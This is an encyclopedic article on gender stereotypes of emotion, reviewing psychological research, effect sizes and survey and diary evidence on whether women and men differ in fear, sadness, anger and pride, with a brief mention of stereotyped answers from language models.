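# Gender stereotypes of emotion: fear, sadness, anger and pride in people, texts and language models

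## What does it mean to say that an emotion is gendered?

Gender stereotypes of emotion are shared beliefs that some emotions are more typical of women and others of men. The familiar stereotypes associate fear and sadness with women, and anger and pride with men. Psychologists have studied such beliefs for about fifty years, and computer scientists have more recently begun looking for them in software that processes and generates text.

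Suppose that a man and a woman each have the same serious argument with a close friend. Someone who hears about the arguments, and knows only each person's gender, has to guess how each of them feels. The stereotyped guess is that the man is angry and the woman is sad. Researchers call this kind of guessing emotion attribution, and the belief behind it a gender-emotion stereotype. The broadest such belief is that women are more emotional than men, which over 90% of people said in an American poll from 2000 cited by Brescoll (2016).

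### Four claims in one phrase

"Anger is a masculine emotion" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind:

- Belief: people think that men get angry more than women do.
- Experience: men really do feel more anger than women.
- Expression: men show more anger than women, whatever either of them feels.
- Norm: people find anger more acceptable in a man than in a woman.

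None of these claims follows from any other. Suppose the man and the woman came away from their arguments with the same mixture of anger and hurt. She has learned that people dislike angry women, and he has learned that they dislike tearful men, so he shouts and she cries. The expression claim and the norm claim are true of this pair, and the experience claim is false. An onlooker who has watched many such scenes will conclude that men are the angrier sex, although the men only show more anger and do not feel more.

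The claims also need different evidence. To study belief, researchers ask people about the typical woman and the typical man. To study norms, they ask what people approve of, or watch how people treat someone who breaks a norm. Observers can record expression directly. Experience is harder to study because the main way to do it is to ask people, and Ekman (1993), in *Facial Expression and Emotion*, warns that even what people say in the middle of an emotion may not reveal what they are feeling. People also know the stereotypes, which may affect how they remember their own feelings. Much confusion comes from using evidence for one claim to support another. For example, a poll in which nine people in ten call women emotional is excellent evidence that the belief is common, but rather poor evidence of how emotional women are.

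### What people are like and what they should be like

The belief claim concerns what psychologists call descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what women and men are like, such as "women cry after arguments." The norm claim concerns prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what women and men should be like, such as "a man shouldn't cry over an argument." A sentence's grammar doesn't always show which kind of stereotype it expresses. "Boys don't cry" is phrased as a description, but adults say it to boys who are crying to tell them to stop.

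*Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* draws a finer distinction. Positive prescriptive stereotypes concern good behaviour that people encourage more in one sex, such as warmth in women and assertiveness in men. Negative proscriptive stereotypes concern bad behaviour that one sex has to avoid more than the other (dominance for women, weakness for men). Proscribed behaviour often looks bad in anyone, but people excuse it sooner in one sex. Where the stereotype holds, for example, people excuse a man sooner than a woman for losing their temper with a friend.

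Beliefs about the sexes are to a large extent beliefs about how they should behave. The usual explanation, which is more an assumption than a research finding, is that women and men live closely together and depend on each other, so people form beliefs about how the other sex acts and also about how it should act.

Researchers do not fully agree on how descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes relate. *Linda's Cars versus Dominik's Dolls*, a study of trainee educators, treats all stereotypes as descriptive and the prescriptive ones as a subset. That seems too simple, since someone can believe that men should not cry but that many do. The difference matters most when someone violates a stereotype. A woman who departs from a descriptive stereotype surprises people, but if she departs from a prescriptive one, she annoys them and they may penalize her socially or at work, which psychologists call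 backlash.

### Feeling, showing, and the rules in between

Emotion experience is what a person feels, and emotion expression is what the person shows in face, voice, words or action. People usually don't distinguish the two in ordinary talk. "She's very emotional" might mean that she feels things strongly or that she cried in a meeting.

Researchers' wording also varies. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, define a gendered emotional stereotype as a generalisation about how people feel based on their gender, such as "men are angry". Barrett (1998) describes a popular belief that women experience and express most emotions more than men do, while men, if they are emotional at all, experience and express more anger. Adams, Hess and Kleck (2015), in *The Intersection of Gender-Related Facial Appearance and Facial Displays of Emotion*, separate expectations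 about what people feel from expectations about what they show. This is safer, because someone can believe that men feel as sad as women after a quarrel but hide it.

The emotion people show can differ from the one they feel, partly because of social norms about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. The standard term for these norms is "display rules", from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. In *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, Ekman recalls coming up with the term while preparing for a second research trip to New Guinea. He was looking for evidence for Darwin's view that facial expressions are the same everywhere, and knew he would have to explain why able anthropologists such as Margaret Mead had come to believe the opposite. Display rules offered a way for both Darwin and Mead to be right. If all people share the same expressions but grow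 up with different rules for using them in public, an outsider who sees mostly public behaviour will see mostly differences.

*Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969) describes four ways a rule can act on an expression. The person may intensify the expression, tone it down, neutralise it, or mask it with a different one. After the argument, a man who is only irritated might play up his anger. A furious woman might tone hers down to mild annoyance, or smile over it. A man close to tears might keep a blank face. Ekman and Friesen, who were writing about deception, thought that such control is often imperfect and that a trace of the suppressed expression can cross the face too briefly for an untrained observer to notice.

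Sex is one of six things they listed as determining which rule applies, along with culture, social situation, role, age and status. *Are you really smiling?*, a paper on emojis, has a similar scheme whose four headings are the person who shows the emotion, the person who sees it, the setting, and the emotion itself. "Men may show anger" therefore leaves out most of the details. A man may be free to shout at a friend at home but not at a judge.

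A display rule that differs by gender is a prescriptive stereotype about expressing emotion. Prescriptive stereotypes can also be about feelings themselves. For example, some people think a mother should not feel angry with her baby, let alone show it.

### How children come to know the rules

Emotion socialisation is how parents, peers, schools and media teach children which emotions to feel and show, and what to say about them. Most research on how parents do this starts from a framework by Eisenberg and colleagues, in which parents teach by reacting to the child's emotions, talking about emotions, and expressing their own. Both *Determinants of Parental Emotion Socialization Behaviors* and *Parent and Peer Emotion Responsivity Styles* set out this framework.

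When a boy comes home after a quarrel with his best friend, his mother may ask what happened and help him work out what to do, or she may tell him to stop snivelling. Researchers would class the first reaction as supportive and the second as unsupportive. Over dinner, the family may discuss why the friend was so upset. The boy has also seen how his parents behave when they quarrel with each other, which has taught him something about anger, whether or not they meant it to. These lessons are gendered if parents do any of this differently with daughters and sons, for example by comforting a girl who cries but dismissing a boy who does.

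Researchers usually define socialisation as shaping what children feel as well as what they show. If a child learns a rule about showing an emotion early enough, it might eventually change the feeling itself, or at least what the person notices and reports. So even solid evidence that adult women feel more sadness than men would not establish the cause. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, treats the size of a difference and its explanation as logically distinct questions. He notes that researchers who stress social learning have nevertheless tended to see the differences as small, while those who stress biology have tended to see at least some of them as large.

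### How big is a difference?

The usual measure of size is the effect size d, also called Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the standard deviations of the two groups are combined into one. Many papers instead report g, which is d corrected for small samples. With N people in total, g is d multiplied by 1 − 3/(4(N − 2) − 1). This shrinks d by about 4% for 20 people and makes almost no difference for 1,000. The sign of d depends on which average is subtracted from the other. Del Giudice gives a positive d to a higher male score, so a d of −0.50 means the female average is half a standard deviation above the male one.

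In an invented example, women average 51 points on a sadness questionnaire and men average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Then d = (51 − 50)/10 = 0.10, taking the women's average first.

If the two groups are drawn as bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, the curves cross at 50.5, halfway between the averages. The overlap consists of the women's curve to the left of the crossing and the men's curve to the right of it. Each piece starts 0.05 standard deviations from its own group's average and contains 48% of that group, so the overlap is 96%.

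If we pick one woman and one man at random, her score will be 1 point higher than his on average. But the gap between two random people varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. The chance that her score is higher is therefore 53 in 100, compared with 50 in 100 for a coin toss.

The table repeats this calculation for some other values. The last column covers extreme scorers, those more than two standard deviations above the lower-scoring group's average, and gives the number from the higher-scoring group for every 100 from the other. Like the example, the table assumes bell curves of equal width, and the last column also assumes groups of equal size.

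| d | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores one of the lower | Higher-group members per 100 of the lower group, at the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96% | 53% | 126 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 56% | 158 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 64% | 294 |
| 0.80 | 69% | 71% | 506 |
| 1.63 | 42% | 88% | about 1,560 |

The bottom row shows the difference in adult height between men and women, averaged across countries, as a useful comparison for the other numbers. Some papers calculate overlap differently, as the shared area divided by all the area that the two curves cover. For a d of 0.10, this gives 92% instead of 96%, so two papers can report different overlaps for identical data.

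Many authors follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Janet Shibley Hyde, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Janet Shibley Hyde Sinks Stereotypes With Data*, calls anything below 0.1 trivial. Del Giudice objects to using such labels at all, because Cohen offered them as rough guesses for planning a study when nothing better was available, and because whether a difference matters depends on the use. A d of 0.10 is useless for guessing how one particular person feels after an argument, but it could matter in planning a clinic that treats only the most severe cases, where it can mean 126 patients of one sex for every 100 of the other. Noisy measurement also makes d look smaller than the true difference.

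The size of the difference researchers find between women and men also depends on how they group their questions. Eagly and Revelle (2022), in *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men*, show that when many items are each slightly more typical of the same sex, a scale that averages them separates women and men much better than the single items do on average. Claims that women and men are similar and claims that they differ can therefore both be correct for the same data.

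When researchers measure a stereotype by asking people how often the typical woman and the typical man feel sad, the standard deviation in the formula for d measures how much the raters disagree with one another, not how much women and men vary. Raters who agree closely will produce a large d even if they all believe the difference is modest. A d of 1 for a belief and a d of 0.10 for reported feelings are therefore on different scales, and dividing one by the other does not show how exaggerated the belief is.

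### Who the research compares, and where text comes in

Most of the research compares only women and men, which Hyde considers a limitation of the field. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did the same because their data recorded only two genders and the psychology they build on also compares two. Del Giudice defends the two-way split because biologists define sex by the size of the reproductive cells, which come in only two types. He adds that a small number of people who are hard to classify will barely change an average. Critics would prefer several overlapping categories, or scores for how masculine or feminine a person is. Del Giudice's defence works better for averages of behaviour than for stereotypes, since an onlooker's guess depends on the category they see. Studies that compare only women and men also don't show what emotions people expect of a non-binary person.

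Many writers use "sex" for biology and "gender" for culture, but this requires a researcher to know the cause of a difference before naming it. Eagly and Revelle use "sex/gender" to avoid prejudging the cause.

People also express their beliefs about emotion in writing. A corpus is a large body of text that researchers collect for study or for training a model. A language model is a program that learns from a corpus to predict which words come next, and can then write text and answer questions.

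The argument with a friend comes from a study of language models by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, who took it from an international survey in which people described emotional moments in their own lives. They instructed a model to answer first as a man and then as a woman, and in their opening example it gave anger for the man and sadness for the woman. This answer is relevant to the belief claim because it may reflect what people have written about men and women, but it isn't evidence that any man was angry.

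## Which emotions do people assign to women and which to men?

Writers on this subject usually cite *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions* (Plant, Hyde, Keltner and Devine, 2000) for a measurement of the stereotype. In the first of its three studies, participants judged how often women and men experience and express each of 19 emotions. They thought that women both feel and show most of the 19 more often than men do, including sadness, fear and sympathy. The clear exceptions were anger and pride, which participants thought men feel and show more often. The other two studies tested whether such beliefs affect how people interpret facial expressions.

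The participants assigned most of the listed emotions to women, whereas the familiar stereotype assigns two to each sex. People may therefore associate fear and sadness with women partly because they believe women are more emotional in general. Anger and pride are more informative, because people assign them to men despite that general belief.

Later writers sometimes overstate this result. Brescoll, for example, writes that people believe women express all emotions more than men except anger and pride. Plant and colleagues claimed this only for "the majority of the 19 emotions", which could be as few as ten, and said that the exceptions "included" anger and pride. Participants may therefore have associated some emotions with neither sex.

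### One emotion at a time

Of the four emotions, sadness has the best-supported gender stereotype. It is on every list of women's emotions, and the belief that women show more of it than men is very strong by the usual measure.

We can be nearly as sure that people assign fear to women, and the evidence comes from more countries. Starting in 1972, the psychologists John Williams and Deborah Best gave university students in 30 countries a list of 300 adjectives and asked whether each went more with women, more with men, or with neither. A psychology textbook from Macmillan, which summarises their results for 25 countries, lists "fearful", "anxious" and "emotional" for women. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 national opinion polls from the United States and found two traits opposed to fear, "courageous" and "calm in emergencies", in the stereotype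 of men.

People associate anger with men in every source, but they don't necessarily approve of men's anger. *Unveiling Gendered Scripts About Basic Emotions and Their Implications* (Pejičić, 2024) describes a cross-cultural study by Diener and Lucas in which people cared more about their future sons learning to suppress anger than about their future daughters doing so. Pejičić's explanation is that people expect anger from boys but not much from girls, and so see little need for a rule against it for girls. If so, "men are angry" is mainly a descriptive stereotype, and people can hold it while wishing that men would calm down.

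The evidence is weakest for pride, partly because the word can mean either satisfaction in something done well or a high opinion of oneself. Eagly and colleagues put "proud" in the same group as "arrogant", "stubborn" and "hardworking", and their published averages are for the whole group. The polls therefore show that Americans assign that group of traits to men, but provide little evidence about pride in particular. The belief about pride also varies between ethnic groups in the United States, as described below.

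*Sex Differences in Emotional Appropriateness* (2019), a UNLV handout that summarises the 2000 study, lists happiness and sympathy as women's emotions, along with love. Sympathy fits the belief that women are warm and caring. Happiness is harder to place. Eagly and colleagues sorted the traits in their polls into three groups (concern for others, self-assertion and competence) and dropped "happy" because it fitted none of them. Its place on the UNLV list shows that people do not assign only painful or helpless emotions to women.

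The sources conflict over disgust and contempt. *Not Only Top-Down*, a review of research on gender-emotion stereotypes, lists both as typically masculine, along with anger and pride, and Pejičić also classes disgust as masculine. But when psychologists asked 136 students in the northeastern United States how easily various people are disgusted, both women and men rated the typical man low and the typical woman high. A second sample of 134 students showed the same pattern. The two findings may be about different things, since a person who rarely feels disgust could still be quick to show it as scorn.

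### How strong is the belief?

In a footnote, Brescoll calculates effect sizes from the published data. The belief that women show more sadness than men has an effect size of d = 2.74, compared with 0.20 for the belief that men are more aggressive than women. She concludes that beliefs about women's expressiveness are often two to four times as large as common beliefs about sex differences in personality and ability. The psychologist Stephanie Shields, whom she cites, calls the belief that women are more emotional the "master stereotype", partly because of its size and partly because people organise other beliefs about women around it.

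If a d of 2.74 described real women and men, a randomly chosen woman would show more sadness than a randomly chosen man 97 times in 100, and sadness would separate the sexes better than height does. People who rate the typical woman on a questionnaire are not claiming that individual women and men differ this much.

The standard deviation used to calculate this d measures disagreement among raters. Suppose raters score how often the typical woman and the typical man show sadness, from 1 (never) to 7 (constantly). The table gives three invented sets of results.

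| Average rating of the typical woman | Average rating of the typical man | Gap | Standard deviation among raters | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 2.74 |
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.365 | 2.74 |

The first two groups of raters believe in the same gap, but d is half as large for the second group because its members' ratings vary more. The third group believes in a gap half as wide as the first group's, but has the same d as the first because its members agree more closely. Brescoll's footnote gives only d, so a reader cannot tell how wide a gap the raters believed in.

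The figure also doesn't show whether people exaggerate the gender difference, because a d for the sadness that women and men actually show is on a different scale. A fair comparison needs the same units, so researchers could, for instance, ask people to guess how many in 100 women and how many in 100 men cried last month, and check the guesses against a survey.

Comparing one belief with another is safer but still has problems. Brescoll's two figures come from separate publications, and raters may agree more closely on one questionnaire than on another. The figures also don't match the "two to four times" claim, which *Not Only Top-Down* repeats, since 2.74 is nearly fourteen times 0.20. And −0.20 seems surprisingly small for a belief as familiar as male aggressiveness, which is another reason not to rely on the exact ratio. The belief about emotion is probably one of the stronger gender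 stereotypes, but "two to four times" is only a rough estimate.

Opinion polls avoid the problem by counting people. In the polls that Eagly and colleagues combined, respondents said whether each trait is truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. If 300 respondents in 1,000 choose women, 500 choose men and 200 say both, then 20% see no difference, and 37.5% of the rest (300 out of 800) choose women. These percentages are easy to understand, but they count someone who thinks women are slightly more emotional the same as someone who thinks women are much more emotional.

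A correlation also avoids the problem of units, because it depends only on whether larger believed differences go with larger real ones. PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* reports on a 2025 analysis in which Eagly and a co-author examined many kinds of gender stereotypes. People were right about the direction of the difference in 85% of cases, and the beliefs shared by a study's participants had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real differences. People overestimated differences in personality, behaviour and social attitudes, and underestimated them in areas such as cognitive ability and occupation. Emotion is closest to personality and behaviour, so people more likely overestimate differences in emotion too, but results for whole domains cannot show whether they do so for sadness or anger.

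### Do people think women feel more, or only show more?

The sources disagree about this. Citing 1992 work by the psychologists Marianne LaFrance and Mahzarin Banaji, Brescoll reports that people believe women and men feel the same types and amounts of emotion and differ only in how much they show. On this account, "women are emotional" means roughly that women show more of what they feel. Brescoll adds that people may then see showing emotion as a lack of self-control, and infer that a woman who cannot hide an emotion cannot keep it from affecting her decisions either.

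Eight years later, by contrast, participants in a study by Plant and colleagues said that women both experience and express most of the emotions more often than men do. A later American study of four ethnic groups also asked about both experience and expression, and the answers to the two questions were generally similar.

The two findings could be less opposed than they look. Participants might see a small difference between women and men in feeling and a much larger one in showing, and a researcher could fairly summarise this as either "they differ on both" or "they differ mainly in showing". The wording of the questions matters too, because a rater could think that women are sad more often but that men grieve just as deeply. Raters may also not really separate feeling from showing. They can't see anyone's feelings, so when a questionnaire asks about experience, they may estimate it from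 what they have seen people show, which would make their answers to the two questions similar.

The belief that men and women differ in showing emotion is better established than the belief that they differ in feeling it. In a 2017 Pew Research Center poll cited by Eagly and colleagues, 87% of Americans said that men and women differ in how they express their feelings. Of those, 58% attributed the difference mainly to society and 42% to biology. Pejičić, reviewing the research, likewise concludes that the image of women as the emotional sex is based mostly on expressiveness.

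People also seem to apply the belief more to others than to themselves. Pejičić and a colleague surveyed Serbian students using an adapted version of Timmers, Fischer and Manstead's questionnaire on beliefs about the emotional behaviour of women and men. Pejičić reports that the gender differences disappeared when people described how they themselves would want to behave. The male students held stronger beliefs than the female students about how people should behave emotionally.

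### What difference does the setting make?

A question about how often women feel sad leaves out the situation. In a 1999 study, Janice Kelly and Sarah Hutson-Comeaux compared emotional events in relationships with events involving achievement, and found that gender-emotion stereotypes depend on the context. Someone who guesses that a woman is sad after an argument with a friend might not make the same guess when she has failed an exam or lost a contract.

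When people are asked to rate women's and men's emotions and no setting is mentioned, they have to imagine one. If they picture women with family and friends and men at work, their answers will mix beliefs about gender with beliefs about those settings. They might then rate women as sadder partly because they think quarrels with friends cause more sadness than setbacks at work.

Kelly and Hutson-Comeaux also asked about emotion that is out of proportion to the event. In a UNLV handout's summary, men over-react to anger and women under-react to it. The study concerned stereotypes, so this is evidence of what people expect, although the handout presents it as actual behavior.

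People are more likely to expect women than men to lose control of their emotions. In a 2000 study by Vanda Zammuner, which Brescoll describes, people predicted how women and men would respond to emotional events. They expected men to control their emotions and do something about the situation, and women to be unable to keep calm and end up confused and bewildered.

Brescoll cites two studies suggesting that a high position only partly cancels the stereotype. Heilman, Block and Martell (1995) had people rate the traits of successful managers, and the successful woman matched the successful man on everything except the emotional items, such as being steady, calm and unsentimental. Fischbach, Lichtenthaler and Horstmann (2015) asked German participants how much one of seven groups (for example men, women, successful managers, or successful female managers) expressed each of 17 emotions. Participants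 thought that successful managers express emotions more like men in general than like women in general. The male participants even placed successful managers closer to ordinary men than to successful female managers. Each participant rated only one group, which is a strength of the design because comparing women and men directly could have prompted participants to exaggerate the contrast.

The belief that women are more emotional does not always carry over into opinions about particular roles. Over 90% of Americans in the 2000 poll called women the more emotional sex, but only 25% in a 2008 National Opinion Research Center poll agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The polls are eight years apart and asked different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

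### Whose women and men?

When American raters describe "the typical woman", it is unclear which woman they have in mind. In three studies from 2006, a team that included a researcher from the 2000 study instead asked people about women and men of their own ethnic group. The team compared European Americans' answers with those of African Americans in the first study, Hispanic Americans in the second and Asian Americans in the third.

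African, Asian, European and Hispanic Americans all held gender stereotypes of emotion, and European Americans drew the sharpest distinctions between women and men. Pride is supposedly one of two emotions that people assign to men. European Americans believed that men express more pride than women, but African Americans reported no difference. European Americans also believed that women express much more love than men, and this gap was smaller among Hispanic and Asian Americans.

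These differences are hard to interpret because each group judged only itself. African Americans may hold different beliefs about pride in general, or they may hold the usual beliefs and see African American women as an exception. To tell which is true, researchers would need people from each group to rate every group. The studies also cannot show what a European American employer, for example, expects of a Black woman.

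In the first study, the researchers planned for a European American woman to collect the data from both European and African Americans. Many African Americans refused to take part, so the team brought in an African American woman, who met far fewer refusals and went on to collect all of that group's data. The two groups therefore also differed in who collected their data, and people may describe the women and men of their own group differently to an insider than to an outsider.

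The three studies recruited from the community and not only from universities, an advantage over much of this research. In one of them, the gap that people saw between women and men in fear, pride, sadness and sympathy varied with age, which a sample of students would have missed.

### Has the pattern lasted?

Most of these measurements are 10 to 30 years old, and women's lives have changed in that time. Eagly and colleagues combined polls of 30,093 American adults from 1946 to 2018. They counted "emotional" as a communal trait, meaning one that turns a person towards others, along with "affectionate", "compassionate" and "sensitive". They counted "proud" as agentic, or concerned with oneself and one's own goals. Over the seven decades, Americans became more likely to assign communal traits to women, while men's lead in agentic traits did not change. Only the stereotype about competence moved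 towards equality, as more people came to see the sexes as equally competent.

Pollsters moved from face-to-face interviews to the telephone and then to online panels, and ten of the older surveys did not explicitly offer "equally true of both" as an answer, although respondents could volunteer it. The researchers reran the analysis with controls for both differences. The results are also averages over groups of traits, which no control can correct for. The average for 13 communal items could rise even if the belief about emotion stayed the same.

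The newest polls have the same limit but cover far more countries. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* describes a 2026 study by Christa Nater and colleagues that used polls of more than 25,000 people in total, from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 in 2023. In every nation, most respondents said that women are more communal and men more agentic.

*Aggregating Emotional Sequences Amplifies the Perception of Women as More Emotional* (Gorges, Porat and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent check on stereotypes about emotions themselves. It reports five studies, run between 2021 and 2025 with 772 participants in total. The first tested whether gender-emotion stereotypes still exist and found that they do, at least among men, since the researchers recruited no women. If men elsewhere hold stronger beliefs about emotional behaviour than women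 do, as the male students in Serbia did, a sample of men will make the stereotype look somewhat stronger than it is in the whole population. Women probably share it, though. In the American polls of recent decades that Brescoll reviewed, both sexes strongly endorsed the idea that women are more emotional than men.

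## How much do women and men differ in these emotions?

To test the stereotypes, researchers ask people to describe their feelings from memory, have them keep a diary of feelings as they happen, or observe what they show. These methods often give different answers. Women usually report more fear and sadness than men when they answer from memory, but this gap mostly disappears in diaries and is very small in children's observed behaviour. The evidence that men are angrier is mixed, and women and men report almost the same amount of pride.

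### How researchers collected the evidence

The best-known international survey of remembered emotions is ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, which the psychologists Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott directed in 37 countries. Nearly 3,000 students each recalled seven occasions, one each for joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. They described what had happened and answered questions such as how strong the feeling was, how long it lasted and how they reacted. The argument with a close friend in the earlier example comes from one of these descriptions.

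Everyone in ISEAR supplied one event per emotion, so the survey can't show whether women get sad more often than men. It can only show how the events differed, for example whether women's sad events felt worse. People probably also chose memorable events, which may not resemble the ones behind their everyday emotions.

Fischer, Mosquera and colleagues (2004), in *Gender and Culture Differences in Emotion*, reanalysed the data for six emotions. They distinguished powerful emotions, such as anger, from powerless ones, such as fear and sadness. Women reported experiencing and expressing more of the powerless emotions, and men more of the powerful ones. Given the design, "more" must mean something like more strongly or for longer, not more often. The researchers expected these differences to depend on women's status in each country, measured with a United Nations index of women's political and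 economic power, but found only a few signs of this.

A newer survey, reported in *Gender inequality and cultural values in explaining gender differences* (Wollast, Lüders and Nugier, 2025), covers fewer countries but far more people. It asked 49,637 people in 24 countries how they had felt over the previous week, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated each emotion from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely), and the researchers averaged the ratings for "anxious", "depressed", "nervous" and "exhausted" into one score for negative emotion. The survey did not cover anger or pride.

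Among diary studies, *Are Women the "More Emotional" Sex?* (Barrett, Robin and colleagues, 1998) is the most useful because the same people described their emotions in two ways. American undergraduates first filled in personality questionnaires with statements such as "I often feel tense and jittery." Then, for seven days, they filled in a form after every social interaction that lasted at least ten minutes, if possible within 15 minutes of its end. They rated how happy, sad, nervous, angry and so on they had felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Of the 104 students who started, 15 dropped out, and the researchers excluded 19 who admitted completing more than a quarter of their forms from memory. That left 28 men and 42 women, who recorded 1,559 interactions with one other person.

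The table shows women's and men's scores from the questionnaire and the diary. The questionnaire scores are totals over eight statements and the diary scores are averages on the five-point scale, so women's and men's scores can be compared only within each method.

| Emotion | Questionnaire, women | Questionnaire, men | Diary, women | Diary, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety ("nervous" in the diary) | 17.48 | 13.71 | 1.61 | 1.69 |
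| Sadness | 19.63 | 16.25 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| Hostility ("angry" in the diary) | 16.85 | 15.36 | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| Positive emotion ("happy" in the diary) | 22.56 | 17.71 | 3.22 | 3.20 |

None of the four diary differences is large enough to rule out chance.

The best evidence on observed behaviour concerns children. A 2013 meta-analysis by the psychologists Tara Chaplin and Amelia Aldao combined the results of 166 studies of emotion shown in the face, voice and behaviour, with 21,709 participants from infants to adolescents. Chaplin and Aldao sorted the emotions into positive ones, internalising ones (turned inward, such as sadness, anxiety and sympathy) and externalising ones (turned outward, such as anger).

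### Fear

Most of the evidence based on people's memories of their emotions suggests that women feel more fear than men. In ISEAR, women reported more fear, along with other powerless emotions. In the questionnaires that Barrett and colleagues used, women scored higher on anxiety by about d = 0.65, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.15.

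The pandemic survey's estimate is smaller and much more precise, at about 0.25. Women averaged higher on negative emotion in all 24 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. However, the score combines anxiety and nervousness with low mood and exhaustion. Anxiety is also not quite the same as fear, since people can be anxious about the future without being frightened of anything in front of them.

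Manfredi (2024), in *Basic Affective Systems and Sex Differences*, surveyed 339 women and 99 men who worked for the Italian city of Brescia and found no significant difference on a fear scale with items such as "I often worry about the future." A sample of this size would usually detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but would miss one of 0.2 more than half the time, so the result is compatible with a small difference. About 30% of the men were police officers, compared with 5% of the women, and a fifth of the women taught in kindergartens or nurseries. One might expect these differences in jobs to widen a gap in reported fear rather than close it.

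In the diaries, the men were very slightly more nervous than the women. But students filled in the forms only after social interactions, so the diaries would not include, for example, the fear someone felt while walking home alone at night.

Observers have found that girls show slightly more internalising emotion than boys (g = 0.10). This figure combines anxiety, sadness and sympathy, so the difference for fear alone could be larger or smaller.

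### Sadness

The results for sadness look similar. Women reported more sadness than men in ISEAR and scored about d = 0.5 higher on the sadness questionnaire that Barrett and colleagues used. In Brescia, sadness was one of the few scales on which women and men differed clearly. The Brescia scale is mainly about separation and loss, with items such as "I tend to think a lot about losing loved ones", so it's narrower than the everyday meaning of sadness.

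The gap in the diaries was only a tenth of a point. However, people are rarely sad after an ordinary conversation, so both averages were close to 1, the lowest possible score, which left little room for a real difference to appear. Women and men might differ in their grief after a death or a break-up without the difference showing up in a typical week of a student's diary.

The only figure for observed behaviour is again the 0.10 for all internalising emotions. *From Developmental Timing to Clinical Visibility* (2026), a review of sex differences in development, interprets results like this as differences in how children express emotion, not in their capacity for it. It also points out that a child can be in great distress without causing much disruption. Counting visible sadness therefore probably misses some sad children, and if boys hide sadness more than girls do, it will miss more boys.

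### Anger

The evidence for the stereotype is weaker for anger. Its best support comes from ISEAR, where men reported more of the powerful emotions. But when Barrett and colleagues gave their students a hostility questionnaire, with statements such as "I often get angry at the way people treat me", the women scored higher, by about d = 0.3. This could be chance, but it is not evidence that men are angrier. Manfredi found no significant difference on scales of general anger, anger at the time, and how often people feel excessively angry. Manfredi also cites a 1995 study by Brody and colleagues in which adult women tended to report more anger than men.

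ISEAR is much larger than either of these studies, but all three could be right. Men might feel or show more anger on the occasions they remember best without getting angry more often in daily life.

In the diaries, men reported more anger than women by less than a tenth of a point. The sex of the other person made about as much difference, with students of both sexes tending to report slightly more anger after talking to a man than to a woman. The researchers had not predicted this and treated it as only a trend.

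Gender differences in observed behaviour vary with age. Chaplin and Aldao found that boys showed more externalising emotion than girls at toddler and preschool age (g = 0.17) and in middle childhood (0.13), but girls showed more in adolescence (0.27). Averaged over all ages, boys showed more (0.09), so the average does not reflect the reversal in adolescence. The gap in externalising emotion was wider when children were alone or with other children, and gender differences in general were narrower when children were with their parents.

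Even in adolescence, where the difference is largest, a randomly chosen girl would show more externalising emotion than a randomly chosen boy only about 58 times in 100. The meta-analysis stops at adolescence, so it doesn't establish whether women continue to show more anger than men.

### Pride

Pride, guilt, shame and embarrassment are the self-conscious emotions. They require people to judge themselves, and they appear in early childhood, once children are aware of themselves. *Gender differences in self-conscious emotional experience* (Else-Quest, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) tested the stereotype that men feel more pride and women feel more of the other three. It combined 697 effect sizes, representing 236,304 individual ratings of these four emotions.

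According to a summary by GoodTherapy, a mental health website, men and women reported virtually identical levels of pride and embarrassment, while women reported slightly more guilt and shame. The stereotype that men feel more pride than women therefore appears to be wrong, at least about what people say they feel. Recall bias would make this result more surprising, because men who adjusted their memories to fit the stereotype would report more pride than they felt.

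There is much less evidence about showing pride. Neither ISEAR nor the diary forms had a question about it. Chaplin and Aldao found that girls showed slightly more positive emotion than boys overall (g = 0.08), and that the difference was larger in middle childhood (0.20) and adolescence (0.28), but pride is only one of many positive emotions. Men might still boast more than women about achievements that both are equally proud of, so the European Americans in the 2006 studies who said that men express more pride than women could be right.

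### Do women show more of what they feel?

The women and men in the diary study reported similar levels of particular emotions, but on general questions women rated their emotions as more intense (3.48 against 3.18) and said they expressed them more (3.33 against 2.87). The difference in expression was clearer, which fits the common view that women and men differ more in showing emotion than in feeling it.

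The difference in expression depended heavily on who the other person was:

| Pair | How much the participant expressed emotion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Man talking to a man | 2.71 |
| Man talking to a woman | 3.18 |
| Woman talking to a woman | 3.29 |
| Woman talking to a man | 3.47 |

Men expressed almost as much emotion as women did when talking with a woman (a gap of only 0.11), but the gap was 0.76 when the conversation was with a man. If this is true outside one group of students, a man comparing how his male and female friends behave towards him will see a much larger difference than a woman will. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some of the conversations between women and men had romantic overtones, which would make them more emotional for both.

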